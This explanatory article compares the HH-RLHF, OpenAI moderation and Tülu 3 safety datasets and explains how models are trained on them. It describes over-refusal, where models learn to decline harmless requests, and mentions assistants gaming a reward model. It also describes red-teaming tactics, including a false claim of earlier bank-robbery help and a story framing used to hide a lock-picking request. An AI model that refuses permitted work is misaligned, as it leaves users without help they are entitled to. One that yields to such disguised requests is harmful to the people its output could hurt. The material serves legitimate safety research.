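# Safety datasets for language models: HH-RLHF, the OpenAI moderation set and the Tülu corpus compared

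## What is a safety dataset, and how does a model learn from one?

A safety dataset is a collection of texts that developers use to teach a language model to decline harmful requests, or to test whether a model or a filter can tell harmful text from harmless. Companies keep much of this data private, so outside researchers depend on public datasets. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) noted that developers had not released the finetuning data for any of the fifty top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, by November 2024.

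Three safety datasets come up often. HH-RLHF records people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected it. The OpenAI moderation set contains 1,680 texts with flags for types of harm. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used it to test a classifier in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. The Tülu corpus, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a large mixture for training a general-purpose assistant, and it combines safety data with mathematics, programming and ordinary chat.

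The three datasets have different uses, so ranking them by size would make little sense. A developer could use all three in one product: Tülu to train the assistant, HH-RLHF to train a second model that scores the assistant's answers, and the moderation set to test the filter that screens messages before they reach the assistant.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of writing. This task does not require it to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", a model at this stage might continue with a question about the capital of Germany, an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). Developers then turn the model into an assistant through post-training, a series of shorter training stages on selected data, including safety data.

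### One request, three records

A safety dataset contains demonstrations, preference pairs or labelled texts. A demonstration is a prompt with one answer for the model to imitate. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A labelled text is marked with any kinds of harm it contains.

Suppose someone types, "My neighbour is away this week. How do I open the lock on her front door?" The person may be a burglar, or a friend who promised to water the plants. Each form of safety dataset would store the request differently.

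| Form | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | **Prompt:** the question. **Answer:** "I can't help you get into someone else's home. If she asked you to look after it, ring her and ask about a spare key." |
| Preference pair | **Prompt:** the question. **Chosen:** "I can't help with that." **Rejected:** "Sure. You can open most front doors with a pick and a small wrench. First…" |
| Labelled text | **Text:** the question. **Flags:** sexual 0, hate 0, violence 0, harassment 0, self-harm 0, sexual/minors 0, hate/threatening 0, violence/graphic 0 |

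The demonstration and the chosen answer are both refusals, meaning they decline to do what the prompt asks. A refusal can be curt, or it can offer an alternative, such as the suggestion about the spare key.

In HH-RLHF, a pair like this one would come from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. Bai and colleagues paid workers to do this and to pick the *more harmful* of two answers at each turn. The worker would have picked the lock-picking tip, which would then become the rejected answer in training.

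The eight zeros in the last row are correct. OpenAI's *moderation-api-release*, the page that accompanies the moderation set, defines categories for sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, plus a severe subcategory for each of the first three. None covers theft or break-ins, so an annotator who follows the definitions would most likely flag nothing in the lock question. A record can also lack a flag, which means the label is unknown.

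### Learning by imitation

Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the answers in demonstrations. It uses the same loss (the number that training tries to make small) as pretraining. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token. Say the model has produced "I" and gives "can't" a probability of 5%. That token adds 3.0 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 90%, it adds 0.1.

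In SFT, the model learns only from the answers. Lambert explains that trainers mask the prompt, so the model reads the question without learning to write such questions. That matters for safety data, where the prompts are often the nastiest part. Learning only from the answers also means that SFT can teach nothing better than the answers in the file, and people did not write all of those. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-4o write new answers to replace any that a weaker model had written.

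A demonstration contains no bad answer. Training on the lock example makes one particular polite refusal more likely. The lock-picking tip becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to one, and every other good reply to the question becomes less likely for the same reason. In practice, models do generalize from one wording to another, but the record doesn't distinguish a differently worded refusal from a burglary manual, because it contains neither.

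### Learning from comparisons

Preference pairs supply that missing contrast, and there are two main ways to train on them. The older way begins with a reward model, a model that learns from preference pairs to score answers. (Bai and colleagues call theirs a preference model.) Developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a small layer that outputs a single number, $r$. For each pair the loss is

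$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a score gap into a predicted probability that a person would prefer the first answer. If the refusal scores 1 point more than the lock-picking tip, the prediction is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the tip scores 1 point more than the refusal, the prediction falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Training therefore raises the score of the answer the person chose relative to the other, and it adjusts the scores most when their order is wrong.

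The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same 73% as scores of 101 and 100. These percentages aren't guaranteed to be right, but Bai and colleagues compared them with actual human choices. Their reward models were very well calibrated when trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, and slightly underconfident when trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

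Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model as a judge. The assistant writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. By this point the two stored answers have done their work. The assistant learns from its own attempts, on prompts that need not come from the dataset at all: Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their comparisons and 369,000 that a language model had written. To keep the assistant from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model:

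$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Bai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to only 0.001 and thought the penalty might have been unnecessary. The deeper weakness is that the reward model only approximates human judgement, so an assistant trained against it for long enough can learn to give answers that score well without being any better.

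Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the pairs directly, with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal as RLHF, high reward minus a penalty (they write its weight as $\beta$). For any reward function $r$, the model that best meets this goal has an exact formula:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

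The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it is very expensive. But the equation also runs backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model: $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, and only score differences matter, it cancels. What remains is the reward-model loss with the assistant's own probabilities in place of the scores:

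$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right).$$

At the start the assistant and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair begins at 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) used to train models on HH-RLHF in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, the odds of the refusal against the lock-picking tip must grow about 22,000-fold to reach a gap of 1. These are odds between whole answers, so small changes to each token add up. If each answer is fifty tokens long, it is enough for each of the refusal's tokens to become about 10% more likely and each of the tip's tokens about 10% less likely.

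Each DPO update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger change for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output can degenerate. In their tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF on summarization and dialogue, and it is much simpler to run. Tülu 3 uses a version that corrects for answer length.

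Whichever method a developer picks, a preference pair records which answer is better, not whether either is acceptable. If the refusal in the lock example is replaced with a worse answer than the tip, one that gives the same instructions and adds advice on when the street is empty, the tip becomes the chosen answer. Training then makes the tip more likely, just as it did the refusal, because the formulas contain no term that distinguishes the two cases.

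Pairs in which both answers are harmful are common in HH-RLHF. Chehbouni and colleagues annotated about 4,200 conversations from its harmlessness part and judged the chosen answer harmful in 43.7% of them. Workers had preferred it only because the alternative was worse. Chehbouni and colleagues did the annotation themselves, so another team might get a different figure, but it would have to be far lower for the problem to be minor.

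Pairs also don't record how strongly a worker preferred one answer to the other. The workers could rate this strength, and Bai and colleagues used the ratings to drop the weakest preferences, but they then gave every remaining pair equal weight.

### Learning to classify

Developers usually use labelled texts to train a separate model that runs alongside the assistant. This guard model is a classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe and writes no text itself. Markov and colleagues built theirs from a small GPT model by replacing its last layer with eight small networks, one for each category. Training moves each network's output towards the record's flag for that category, so a text flagged for violence and harassment raises those two outputs and lowers the other six. The developer decides what score is high enough to act on. OpenAI advises developers to use the results of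 its current moderation models to filter content, send a request to a human reviewer, or take action against an account.

Such a filter does not change the assistant behind it. The 1,680 public texts are the classifier's test set. OpenAI trained the classifier on other data, including user traffic that it cannot share. Anyone who trains a guard model on the public texts can no longer use them to test that model fairly.

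A labelled text contains no reply, so it cannot show what a good one would be. A sample record in RedaAlami's *OpenAIMod*, a public copy of the OpenAI moderation set, begins with a teenager who is thinking about suicide. A self-harm flag on that text could trigger a block or an alert, but the teenager most needs a careful reply, which the set's eight flags cannot describe.

A zero in every category is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a text is harmless or that its harm lies outside the list. The lock question therefore gets the same labels as a request for a pancake recipe. Markov and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with context. Their scheme labels "I will kill you" as violence, although the same words may be fine in a novel.

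### Over-refusal and disguised requests

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. "I'm locked out. How do I open the lock on my front door?" shares most of its words with the question about the neighbour, and a model that has learned to refuse whenever locks come up will refuse this too. Chehbouni and colleagues call refusals triggered by certain keywords or topics "exaggerated safety".

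A dataset can teach a model to refuse safe requests by leaving out harmless examples. If every question about locks comes with a refusal, refusing them all is the easiest way for the model to reach a low loss, and no example penalizes it for doing so. The fix is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question from someone locked out of their home. A demonstration would answer that question with help, such as suggesting a locksmith or the back door. A preference pair would mark a refusal as the rejected response. For a guard model, the equivalent would be a text that looks suspicious but has no flags. Tülu 3 includes contrastive prompts of this sort, and Lambert and colleagues found that they helped keep the model from refusing safe requests. Tests need harmless prompts too, because a model that declines everything gets a perfect score on a test made only of harmful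 ones.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and answer a disguised request, which is a harmful request worded to hide its purpose. Many papers call this an adversarial prompt or a jailbreak. The burglar might ask for a short story in which a retired locksmith teaches a niece, step by step, to open a particular make of front door. A model that judges requests by surface features could write the story and still refuse to help the person who is locked out. The safety prompts in Tülu 3 therefore mix plain and disguised wording, and include both harmless and harmful requests of each kind.

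## How was HH-RLHF collected, and what is in it?

HH-RLHF ("HH" stands for "helpful and harmless") combines two collections of conversations, one from a helpfulness task and one from a red-teaming task. US workers produced both by chatting with Anthropic's language models, nearly all of which had 52 billion parameters.

Bai and colleagues report that workers on both tasks used almost the same chat window. A worker typed a message and saw two answers, which could come from the same model or from two different ones. The worker chose one on a scale that also recorded how strongly they preferred it. The chosen answer became part of the conversation, and the worker typed another message to get two new answers. Each choice produced one comparison, and a typical conversation contained about four comparisons.

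### Two tasks with opposite directions

In the helpfulness task, workers asked for anything an assistant can do with text, such as answering a question or editing a document, and picked the more helpful and honest answer. Bai and colleagues told them to click near the middle of the scale if the two answers were equally good or both had serious problems. The researchers later dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences, which should have removed many pairs without a good answer from this part of the data.

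In the red-teaming task, workers tried to make the assistant misbehave and picked the *more harmful* answer. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A worker read a short list of example topics, wrote a line about the planned attack, and then pursued one topic for about four turns. The researchers didn't define "harmful" for the workers, but partway through the project they sent their regular workers some suggestions. One was to claim that the assistant had given useful tips on robbing a bank the day before, and to ask for a few more. Another was to count confident factual errors as harmful. For the helpfulness task, they suggested requests that look bad but aren't, such as turning an angry email full of curse words into a friendly one.

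In the public files, Anthropic has already reversed the red-teaming choices for training, so the answer the worker picked is labeled "rejected" and the one the worker passed over is labeled "chosen". Anyone can undo this by swapping the labels. Bai and colleagues warn that reversing the preferences in this way would produce a harmful system, and they mention a bug that once accidentally had a similar effect when researchers were training GPT-2, an older OpenAI model.

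The relabelling leaves the conversation itself as it was, and the conversation always continued from the answer that the worker had picked. Here is how the lock question from the previous section might have gone, in an invented example:

| Turn | Worker's message | Picked as more harmful, stored as "rejected" | Passed over, stored as "chosen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I open the lock on my neighbour's front door? | A tip about picks and wrenches | "I can't help with that." |
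| 2 | Where would I get a pick? | The name of a shop | "I'm not sure what you mean." |
| 3 | What if she has an alarm? | Advice on switching it off | Advice on being quick |

In turn 2, both stored texts begin with the lock question and the lock-picking tip, without the refusal from turn 1, because the worker's conversation continued from the tip. By turn 3, the assistant has been helping a burglar for two turns, and even the less harmful of its answers is bad. Each conversation has about four comparisons, so roughly three-quarters of the red-teaming pairs come after the first turn, and their prompts already contain at least one answer that a worker picked for being more harmful.

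Bai and colleagues describe the helpfulness conversations as going "up" in desirability and the red-teaming ones as going "down". As a result, they say, their models never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request might look like beyond the first turn. They had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains what is wrong with a request and perhaps talks the person out of it. To learn that from conversations, a model needs examples in which the assistant declines, the user pushes back, and the assistant handles it well. But a red-teaming conversation could continue from a refusal only when the other answer was no worse. A flat "I can't answer that" is also easy to learn and probably enough for a very good harmlessness score.

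Chehbouni and colleagues annotated chosen answers by hand and found few good ones. They judged 43.7% harmful and another 44.5% harmless only because the model had failed, by producing nonsense, repeating the question or asking for more information. In the remaining 11.8%, the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.

Anthropic had workers continue each conversation from the more harmful answer because the researchers wanted to find out how far a determined user could push a model, and two answers per turn gave each attack twice as many chances to succeed. In early versions of the experiment, some workers also found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the *less* harmful answer, and they made mistakes. Bai and colleagues nevertheless recommend that others training harmless assistants have workers pick the better answer, with clearer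 instructions. This would change which answer the conversation continues from, and therefore what all the later pairs contain, but it would not change the labels, because picking the worse of two answers also identifies the better one.

### Three batches, from three kinds of model

The models in the chat window improved over the course of the project, and Bai and colleagues divide the comparisons into three batches accordingly.

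| Batch | What wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model without training on human feedback | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model selecting its best answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | none |
| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Anthropic's researchers trained the base model using context distillation, which makes a model behave roughly as it would with a prompt, without the prompt taking up space in every conversation. They wrote example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and placed them in front of other texts. They recorded which next tokens a language model predicted with the examples present, then trained a model to make the same predictions without them.

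For the second batch, the researchers trained a reward model on the base data and used it for rejection sampling. The language model wrote several answers to each message, usually 16, the reward model scored them all, and the worker saw only the best one or two. This improved the answers without changing the language model, but generating so many took time. Workers complained about the wait, and Anthropic raised their pay.

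The online batch came from models trained with RLHF. For about five weeks, the researchers collected comparisons on their latest models, added them to the data, trained new reward models and assistants from scratch, and gave the new assistants to the workers. They wanted more examples of very good answers, because reward models are least reliable on these and the earlier batches rarely contained them. Choosing between good answers is also harder. On held-out comparisons, the final reward model agreed with the workers 74% of the time for the base batch, 70% for rejection sampling and 67% for the online batch. Some workers could also rewrite an answer during this phase, and the rewrite was then paired with the original. These edits affected less than 10% of the online data, so models wrote nearly all the assistant text in HH-RLHF.

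The red-teaming data reflects almost none of this improvement, because about 95% of its comparisons come from the base model, compared with 37% of the helpfulness comparisons. The base model was also the weakest of the three on safety. Ganguli and colleagues found that prompted models of this type were no harder to red-team than a plain language model given a single example conversation. Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, although the researchers had the impression that these models stayed harmless mainly by being evasive.

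A weak model is useful here because it readily produces the harmful answers that a reward model must learn to score low. To collect this training data, Ganguli and colleagues made 17,739 attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, and at most about 3,000 on any other model they tested. But a weak model is a poor source of answers to score high. The small share of acceptable answers is therefore probably due both to the conversations' turn toward harm and to the model that wrote the answers. Changing the workers' instructions would have addressed only the first cause.

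### Who did the work

Bai and colleagues started with US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and invited only those with the site's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept working with those whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They assumed good writers would also be good judges of answers, and did not filter workers by the quality of their labels.

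Anthropic's researchers had tried something closer to the usual method, in which workers review one another's choices. Reviewers agreed less often with workers who raised difficult subjects, because answers to difficult questions are harder to rank, so the method penalized those workers unfairly. This is a fair reason not to use agreement scores as a filter, but the assumption about good writers remains untested. A later check found that workers and the researchers agreed on only about 63% of choices.

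The regular workers eventually numbered around 30. Half came from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, where Anthropic could pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a given week, partly because they were paid per task, which rewards speed. Of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 19 described themselves as white and 20 had at least a college degree.

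Mechanical Turk workers outside this group received mainly red-teaming tasks, on a less regular schedule. The red-teaming data probably rely more on people whose writing nobody had vetted, though the researchers do not report the shares. Ganguli and colleagues count 324 workers in their red-teaming project, of whom about 50 made about 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. Some worked faster by reusing a template. They asked for an insulting word, beginning with a given letter, for a given group, then changed the letter and the group and asked again. The red-teaming conversations may therefore be less varied than their large number suggests.

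### What Anthropic released

Anthropic published the helpfulness comparisons with the paper in April 2022 and later added the red-teaming comparisons to the same GitHub repository. Each record contains two texts, "chosen" and "rejected", which share the same conversation but end with different assistant replies. The records have no field for the worker who made the choice or for the type of harm.

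In one of the milder red-teaming entries that Chehbouni and colleagues found, a worker asks what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. A record of this kind contains two texts, both of which include the question. The "rejected" text ends with the reply that the worker thought more harmful, and the "chosen" text ends with the other. Both replies seem harmless here, but the pair has the same weight in training as one about a violent crime.

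The files are split into training and test sets. For most of their own experiments, Bai and colleagues trained on 95% of the data from the first two batches and tested on the other 5%. They held back 35% when they needed a larger test set to check whether their reward models' probabilities were accurate. Chehbouni and colleagues found that helpfulness data make up about 73% of the release, and counted about 42,000 harmlessness pairs. That count matches the size of the base batch alone, and Anthropic's data card, which accompanies the files, also lists harmlessness data only from the base models. The 2,000 red-teaming comparisons from rejection sampling therefore appear to be missing.

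The data card also warns developers against using the dataset for supervised training of a chat assistant, because the resulting model is likely to be harmful. Anthropic meant the pairs for training reward models. In the red-teaming records, the "chosen" text includes earlier assistant turns that workers picked for being more harmful, and a model fine-tuned on the whole text learns to imitate them. Training only on the last reply avoids that problem, but many of the last replies are themselves harmful or useless. A reward model is less affected because it only compares the two final replies.

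Even so, SFT on the chosen replies is a normal first step before DPO. Chehbouni and colleagues did it for one pass through the data, following Rafailov and colleagues' procedure.

The repository also holds a separate dataset that is easy to confuse with the harmlessness pairs. In August 2022 Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 transcripts of red-teaming conversations, collected between November 2021 and June 2022. A transcript is one whole conversation rather than a preference pair, but it comes with much more information:

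- the size and type of the model under attack;
- the worker's description of the attack and rating of its success, from 0 to 4;
- an anonymous number for the worker, and the site that the worker came from;
- an automatic harmlessness score for the assistant's worst reply;
- for a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, tags for the topic.

These transcripts also cover models that the harmlessness pairs leave out. The attacks were on four types of model in three sizes, and 7,871 of them were on models trained with RLHF. The transcripts are therefore more useful than the preference pairs for studying how people attack a model with safety training. But the two datasets overlap. Comparisons from attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model went into training the reward models, and the same model accounts for almost half of the transcripts. A developer who trains a model on the harmlessness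 pairs and tests it on the transcripts will probably test it on some of the conversations it trained on.

Ganguli and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove transcripts that seemed to contain personal details such as addresses and phone numbers, and expected it to make some mistakes. They ask people not to use the transcripts to train more harmful models or treat them as a complete list of harms or attacks. Anthropic hosts the transcripts but does not maintain them, and planned no corrections or additions.

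## What is in the OpenAI moderation set, and how was it labelled?

The OpenAI moderation set contains the 1,680 texts on which Markov and colleagues tested their classifier. OpenAI released it as a single compressed file, with a page of notes (OpenAI, *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"*, 2022) and an MIT licence that allows almost any reuse.

Markov and colleagues took the texts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from the output of language models. They left out production data (text from customers who use OpenAI's models) and kept a second test set containing such data private. About 4% of the public texts are not in English. The researchers do not give the share of model-written texts or flag them in the data, so outsiders cannot check whether a classifier is more accurate on model-written text than on web text. *New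 and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which announced the release, mentions only the Common Crawl data.

### Texts rather than prompts

Later papers often call these texts "prompts", though many are not requests to an assistant and none comes with a response. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on Meta's first guard model, lists "1,680 prompt examples". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports 1,158 safe prompts, 522 unsafe prompts and no responses.

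The word causes few problems in tests of guard models, which only label text. But some guard models expect a user's message and an assistant's reply in separate slots, so the researcher has to choose one. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) notes that the Common Crawl text resembles neither, and puts it in the reply slot with the user's message left empty.

The confusion matters more when someone uses the texts as prompts for an assistant. *aiXamine* (2025), which presents a testing platform for language models, describes the set as prompts that "incite unsafe model responses". The platform gives the texts to a model, runs each reply through OpenAI's moderation service, and reports the share of replies that are not flagged. If a text is a violent paragraph from a crime novel with no instruction attached, a model might summarize it or ask what the user wants. Either reply would probably go unflagged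 even if the model had no safety training, so a high score is weak evidence that the model declines harmful requests.

### Eight flags and the levels behind them

A harm taxonomy is the list of harm categories and definitions that annotators use to label a dataset. Markov and colleagues' taxonomy has five main categories, three of which they divided into levels of severity. Level zero covers content that touches on the category's subject but is acceptable.

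| Category | Undesired content | Acceptable content |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual (S) | **S1:** erotic content that depicts nothing illegal<br>**S2:** sexual acts that could be illegal in real life<br>**S3:** sexual content involving minors | **S0:** non-erotic or contextual content, such as medical or sex-education material |
| Hate (H) | **H1:** derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements<br>**H2:** hateful content with threats or calls for violence | **H0.a:** neutral statements that mention a group's identity<br>**H0.b:** hate speech in context, such as a quotation with commentary |
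| Violence (V) | **V1:** threats of violence, or support for it<br>**V2:** extremely graphic violence | **V0:** neutral depictions of violence in context |
| Self-harm (SH) | Graphic descriptions of self-harm, or support for it | No separate level |
| Harassment (HR) | Content that people may use to torment or annoy someone in real life, or that makes harassment more likely | No separate level |

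Only levels S3, H2 and V2 have their own flags in the public file, so S1 and S2 texts both have a 1 for sexual content. Markov and colleagues contrast a call to kill all members of a group with the claim that its members are dishonest. Both are hateful, but only the call to kill also belongs under H2. The researchers report that such subdivisions can greatly reduce disagreement during labelling.

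Level zero contains some of the hardest cases for a classifier. One sentence in the training data is, "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail." It mentions killing a group of people but isn't hateful. In the public file, a sentence like this just gets a 0 for hate. A developer checking whether a filter wrongly blocks sex education or quoted slurs therefore can't select those texts by label and has to read through the zeros to find them.

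The definitions in OpenAI's notes also differ somewhat from those in the paper. The paper defines self-harm as *graphic* descriptions or support, while the notes include any content that depicts acts of self-harm. In the notes, violence (V) means content that promotes or glorifies violence or celebrates suffering, but V2 covers death and injury in extreme graphic detail, with no requirement that the content approve of them. A surgeon's detailed war memoir might therefore fit V2 and not V, although the paper treats V2 as a part of V. These differences matter because researchers often paste a short version of the taxonomy into a guard model's instructions, as the *Llama Guard* team did. The annotators had much longer instructions with many examples, but Markov and colleagues did not include those instructions in their paper.

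OpenAI has changed its categories since 2022. When the set was released, OpenAI was already revising the harassment category, and the public moderation service did not yet offer it. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories for the current service and defines violence to include any depiction of death, violence or injury. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports tests of newer guard models on the 2022 set using the company's internal policies, with one adapted to account for later changes.

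### Scoring records with missing flags

When a flag is missing because OpenAI does not know the label, researchers have to decide how to score it. For example, an invented record for the sentence "Everyone in the office should ignore her until she quits" might have 0 for hate and violence and no entry for harassment. The sentence is then labelled as neither hateful nor violent, but whether it counts as harassment is unknown.

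If a researcher records a missing harassment label as 0 and a classifier flags the text for harassment, the result counts as a false alarm, even though the classifier may well be right. It is safer to leave the text out when scoring harassment and keep it for the other two categories. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of when automated moderation should call in a human, treats each pair of a text and a label as a separate test item. The 1,680 texts and eight categories allow at most 13,440 pairs, and those with missing labels are excluded.

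Missing labels can make it harder to tell whether a text is safe or unsafe overall. A text with a 1 in any category is unsafe, even if other labels are missing. But a text with only zeros and missing labels could be either, so the 1,158 texts that *On Calibration* counts as safe may include some with missing labels.

### Finding rare harm in real traffic

OpenAI's main difficulty in collecting the classifier's separate training data was that harmful text is rare in production traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.09% of a random sample and hateful threats in 0.03%.

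The researchers therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the texts that people label next. They needed an initial classifier, but public datasets had little on self-harm or graphic violence. So they had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, write examples from templates with randomly chosen details. One prompt was for a forum post about self-harm, narrated by a teenage friend, with some writing errors and the word "camera", but without the phrase "self-harm".

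After that, each round of active learning had three stages:

1. The researchers drew a large random batch of production text, masked personal details, and scored every text with the latest classifier.
2. They selected texts for labelling by three routes at once: at random, from texts that scored above a threshold in some category, and from texts that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
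3. They combined the selections and reweighted them using metadata, so that large groups of similar origin did not crowd out small ones. The weight grew with the square root of a group's size, so a group of 10,000 texts would count ten times as much as a group of 100, rather than a hundred times.

To measure the benefit of active learning, OpenAI trained two classifiers, both starting from 6,000 labelled public texts. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 production texts, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them. OpenAI chose these texts by active learning for one classifier and at random for the other.

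| Label | Random sampling | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Sexual/minors | 0.24% | 2.42% |
| Hate/threatening | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Violence/graphic | 0.25% | 4.27% |
| Any undesired label | 3.4% | about 40% |

At these rates, 2,000 texts chosen by active learning would include about 37 with self-harm content, compared with about two in a random batch. The classifier also improved more in every category when trained on the actively chosen texts than on random ones.

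But the threshold and uncertainty routes depend on what the classifier already recognizes. If it confidently scores a type of harm as safe, texts of that type can enter the training data only through the random route, at roughly the rates in the left-hand column. Active learning is therefore probably much better at finding more examples of harms the classifier already recognizes than at discovering harms it misses.

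### Labelling and checking the training data

OpenAI hired annotators through outside vendors. Counsellors vetted them before they agreed to the work, and annotators could stop at any time. Markov and colleagues tried to make the written instructions concrete enough that annotators would rarely rely on their own judgement. In regular calibration sessions, Markov and colleagues reviewed borderline texts and cases where an annotator disagreed with an OpenAI auditor, then added examples and sharper definitions to the instructions.

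The auditors also checked finished labels. Simple agreement on random texts would have been a poor measure, because an annotator who never flagged self-harm would still be right about 99.9% of the time. For each category, the auditors instead drew ten texts that annotators had flagged and ten that the classifier considered more likely than not to be harmful. They then took their own labels as correct and calculated the annotators' F1 score:

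$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the annotators flagged. Suppose the auditor confirms that eight of the ten flagged texts are harmful. The auditor also finds six harmful texts among the ten that the classifier suspects. The annotators had flagged four of those six and none of the other four. That makes 12 correct flags, two false alarms and two misses, so precision, recall and F1 are all 12/14, or 0.86.

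This is a better check than overall agreement, and separate scores showed which categories needed retraining. With only 20 texts per category, though, a single verdict can noticeably change the score. If the auditor rejected one more flag in the example, F1 would fall to 0.81. The audit also can't catch a harmful text that both the annotator and the classifier miss, because it appears on neither list. Markov and colleagues do not report their annotators' scores.

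The researchers also checked the whole training set for labelling mistakes. They split the data in half, trained a separate classifier on each half, and had each one score the other half, because a classifier might repeat wrong labels it had memorized from its own training data. When a prediction disagreed with the existing label, they marked the text as suspect, and they audited a random portion of the suspects. If more than 30% of that portion had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the suspects. The method works best on scattered errors. If annotators consistently misread a rule, both halves contain the same mistake, and both classifiers will probably learn it.

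### What unbalanced examples taught the classifier

A classifier can learn the wrong pattern from correctly labelled examples if they are unbalanced. Markov and colleagues found that theirs could label the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate. They suspected the cause was 21 training sentences containing the phrase, 17 hateful and four not, from a public collection of test cases by Röttger and colleagues. The classifier could predict most of these labels from the phrase alone, without learning what made the 17 hateful. Unbalanced examples can also teach an assistant to refuse every question about locks.

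To find other phrases like this, the researchers deleted words from training texts one at a time until the classifier's score fell below 0.8. The remaining words were the ones the classifier relied on. On average, this cut a text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were indeed unsafe, but some of the rest showed that full stops were adding to the score or that the classifier had memorized whole examples. Red-teaming also found that the "#" symbol raised hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets, and that the word "black" raised them even in "I hate black cats!"

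The researchers responded with 69,000 curated synthetic texts, including pairs built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". That sentence is hateful when the subject is an ethnic group but harmless when it is "black blanket". The classifier has to learn the combination of subject and insult, because neither is enough to predict the label alone. Markov and colleagues measured the effect with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This score runs from 0 to 1 and suits rare categories because correctly passing harmless text does not raise it. On production data, the AUPRC for hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

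OpenAI still cited that result in 2026, but it looks less impressive beside other results from the same experiments. Adding 60,000 labelled production texts raised the score much further, to 0.843. The score for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093 when the synthetic texts were added. With a training method that reduces the differences a model learns between public and production text, the synthetic texts also slightly lowered the score for hate, from 0.491 to 0.476.

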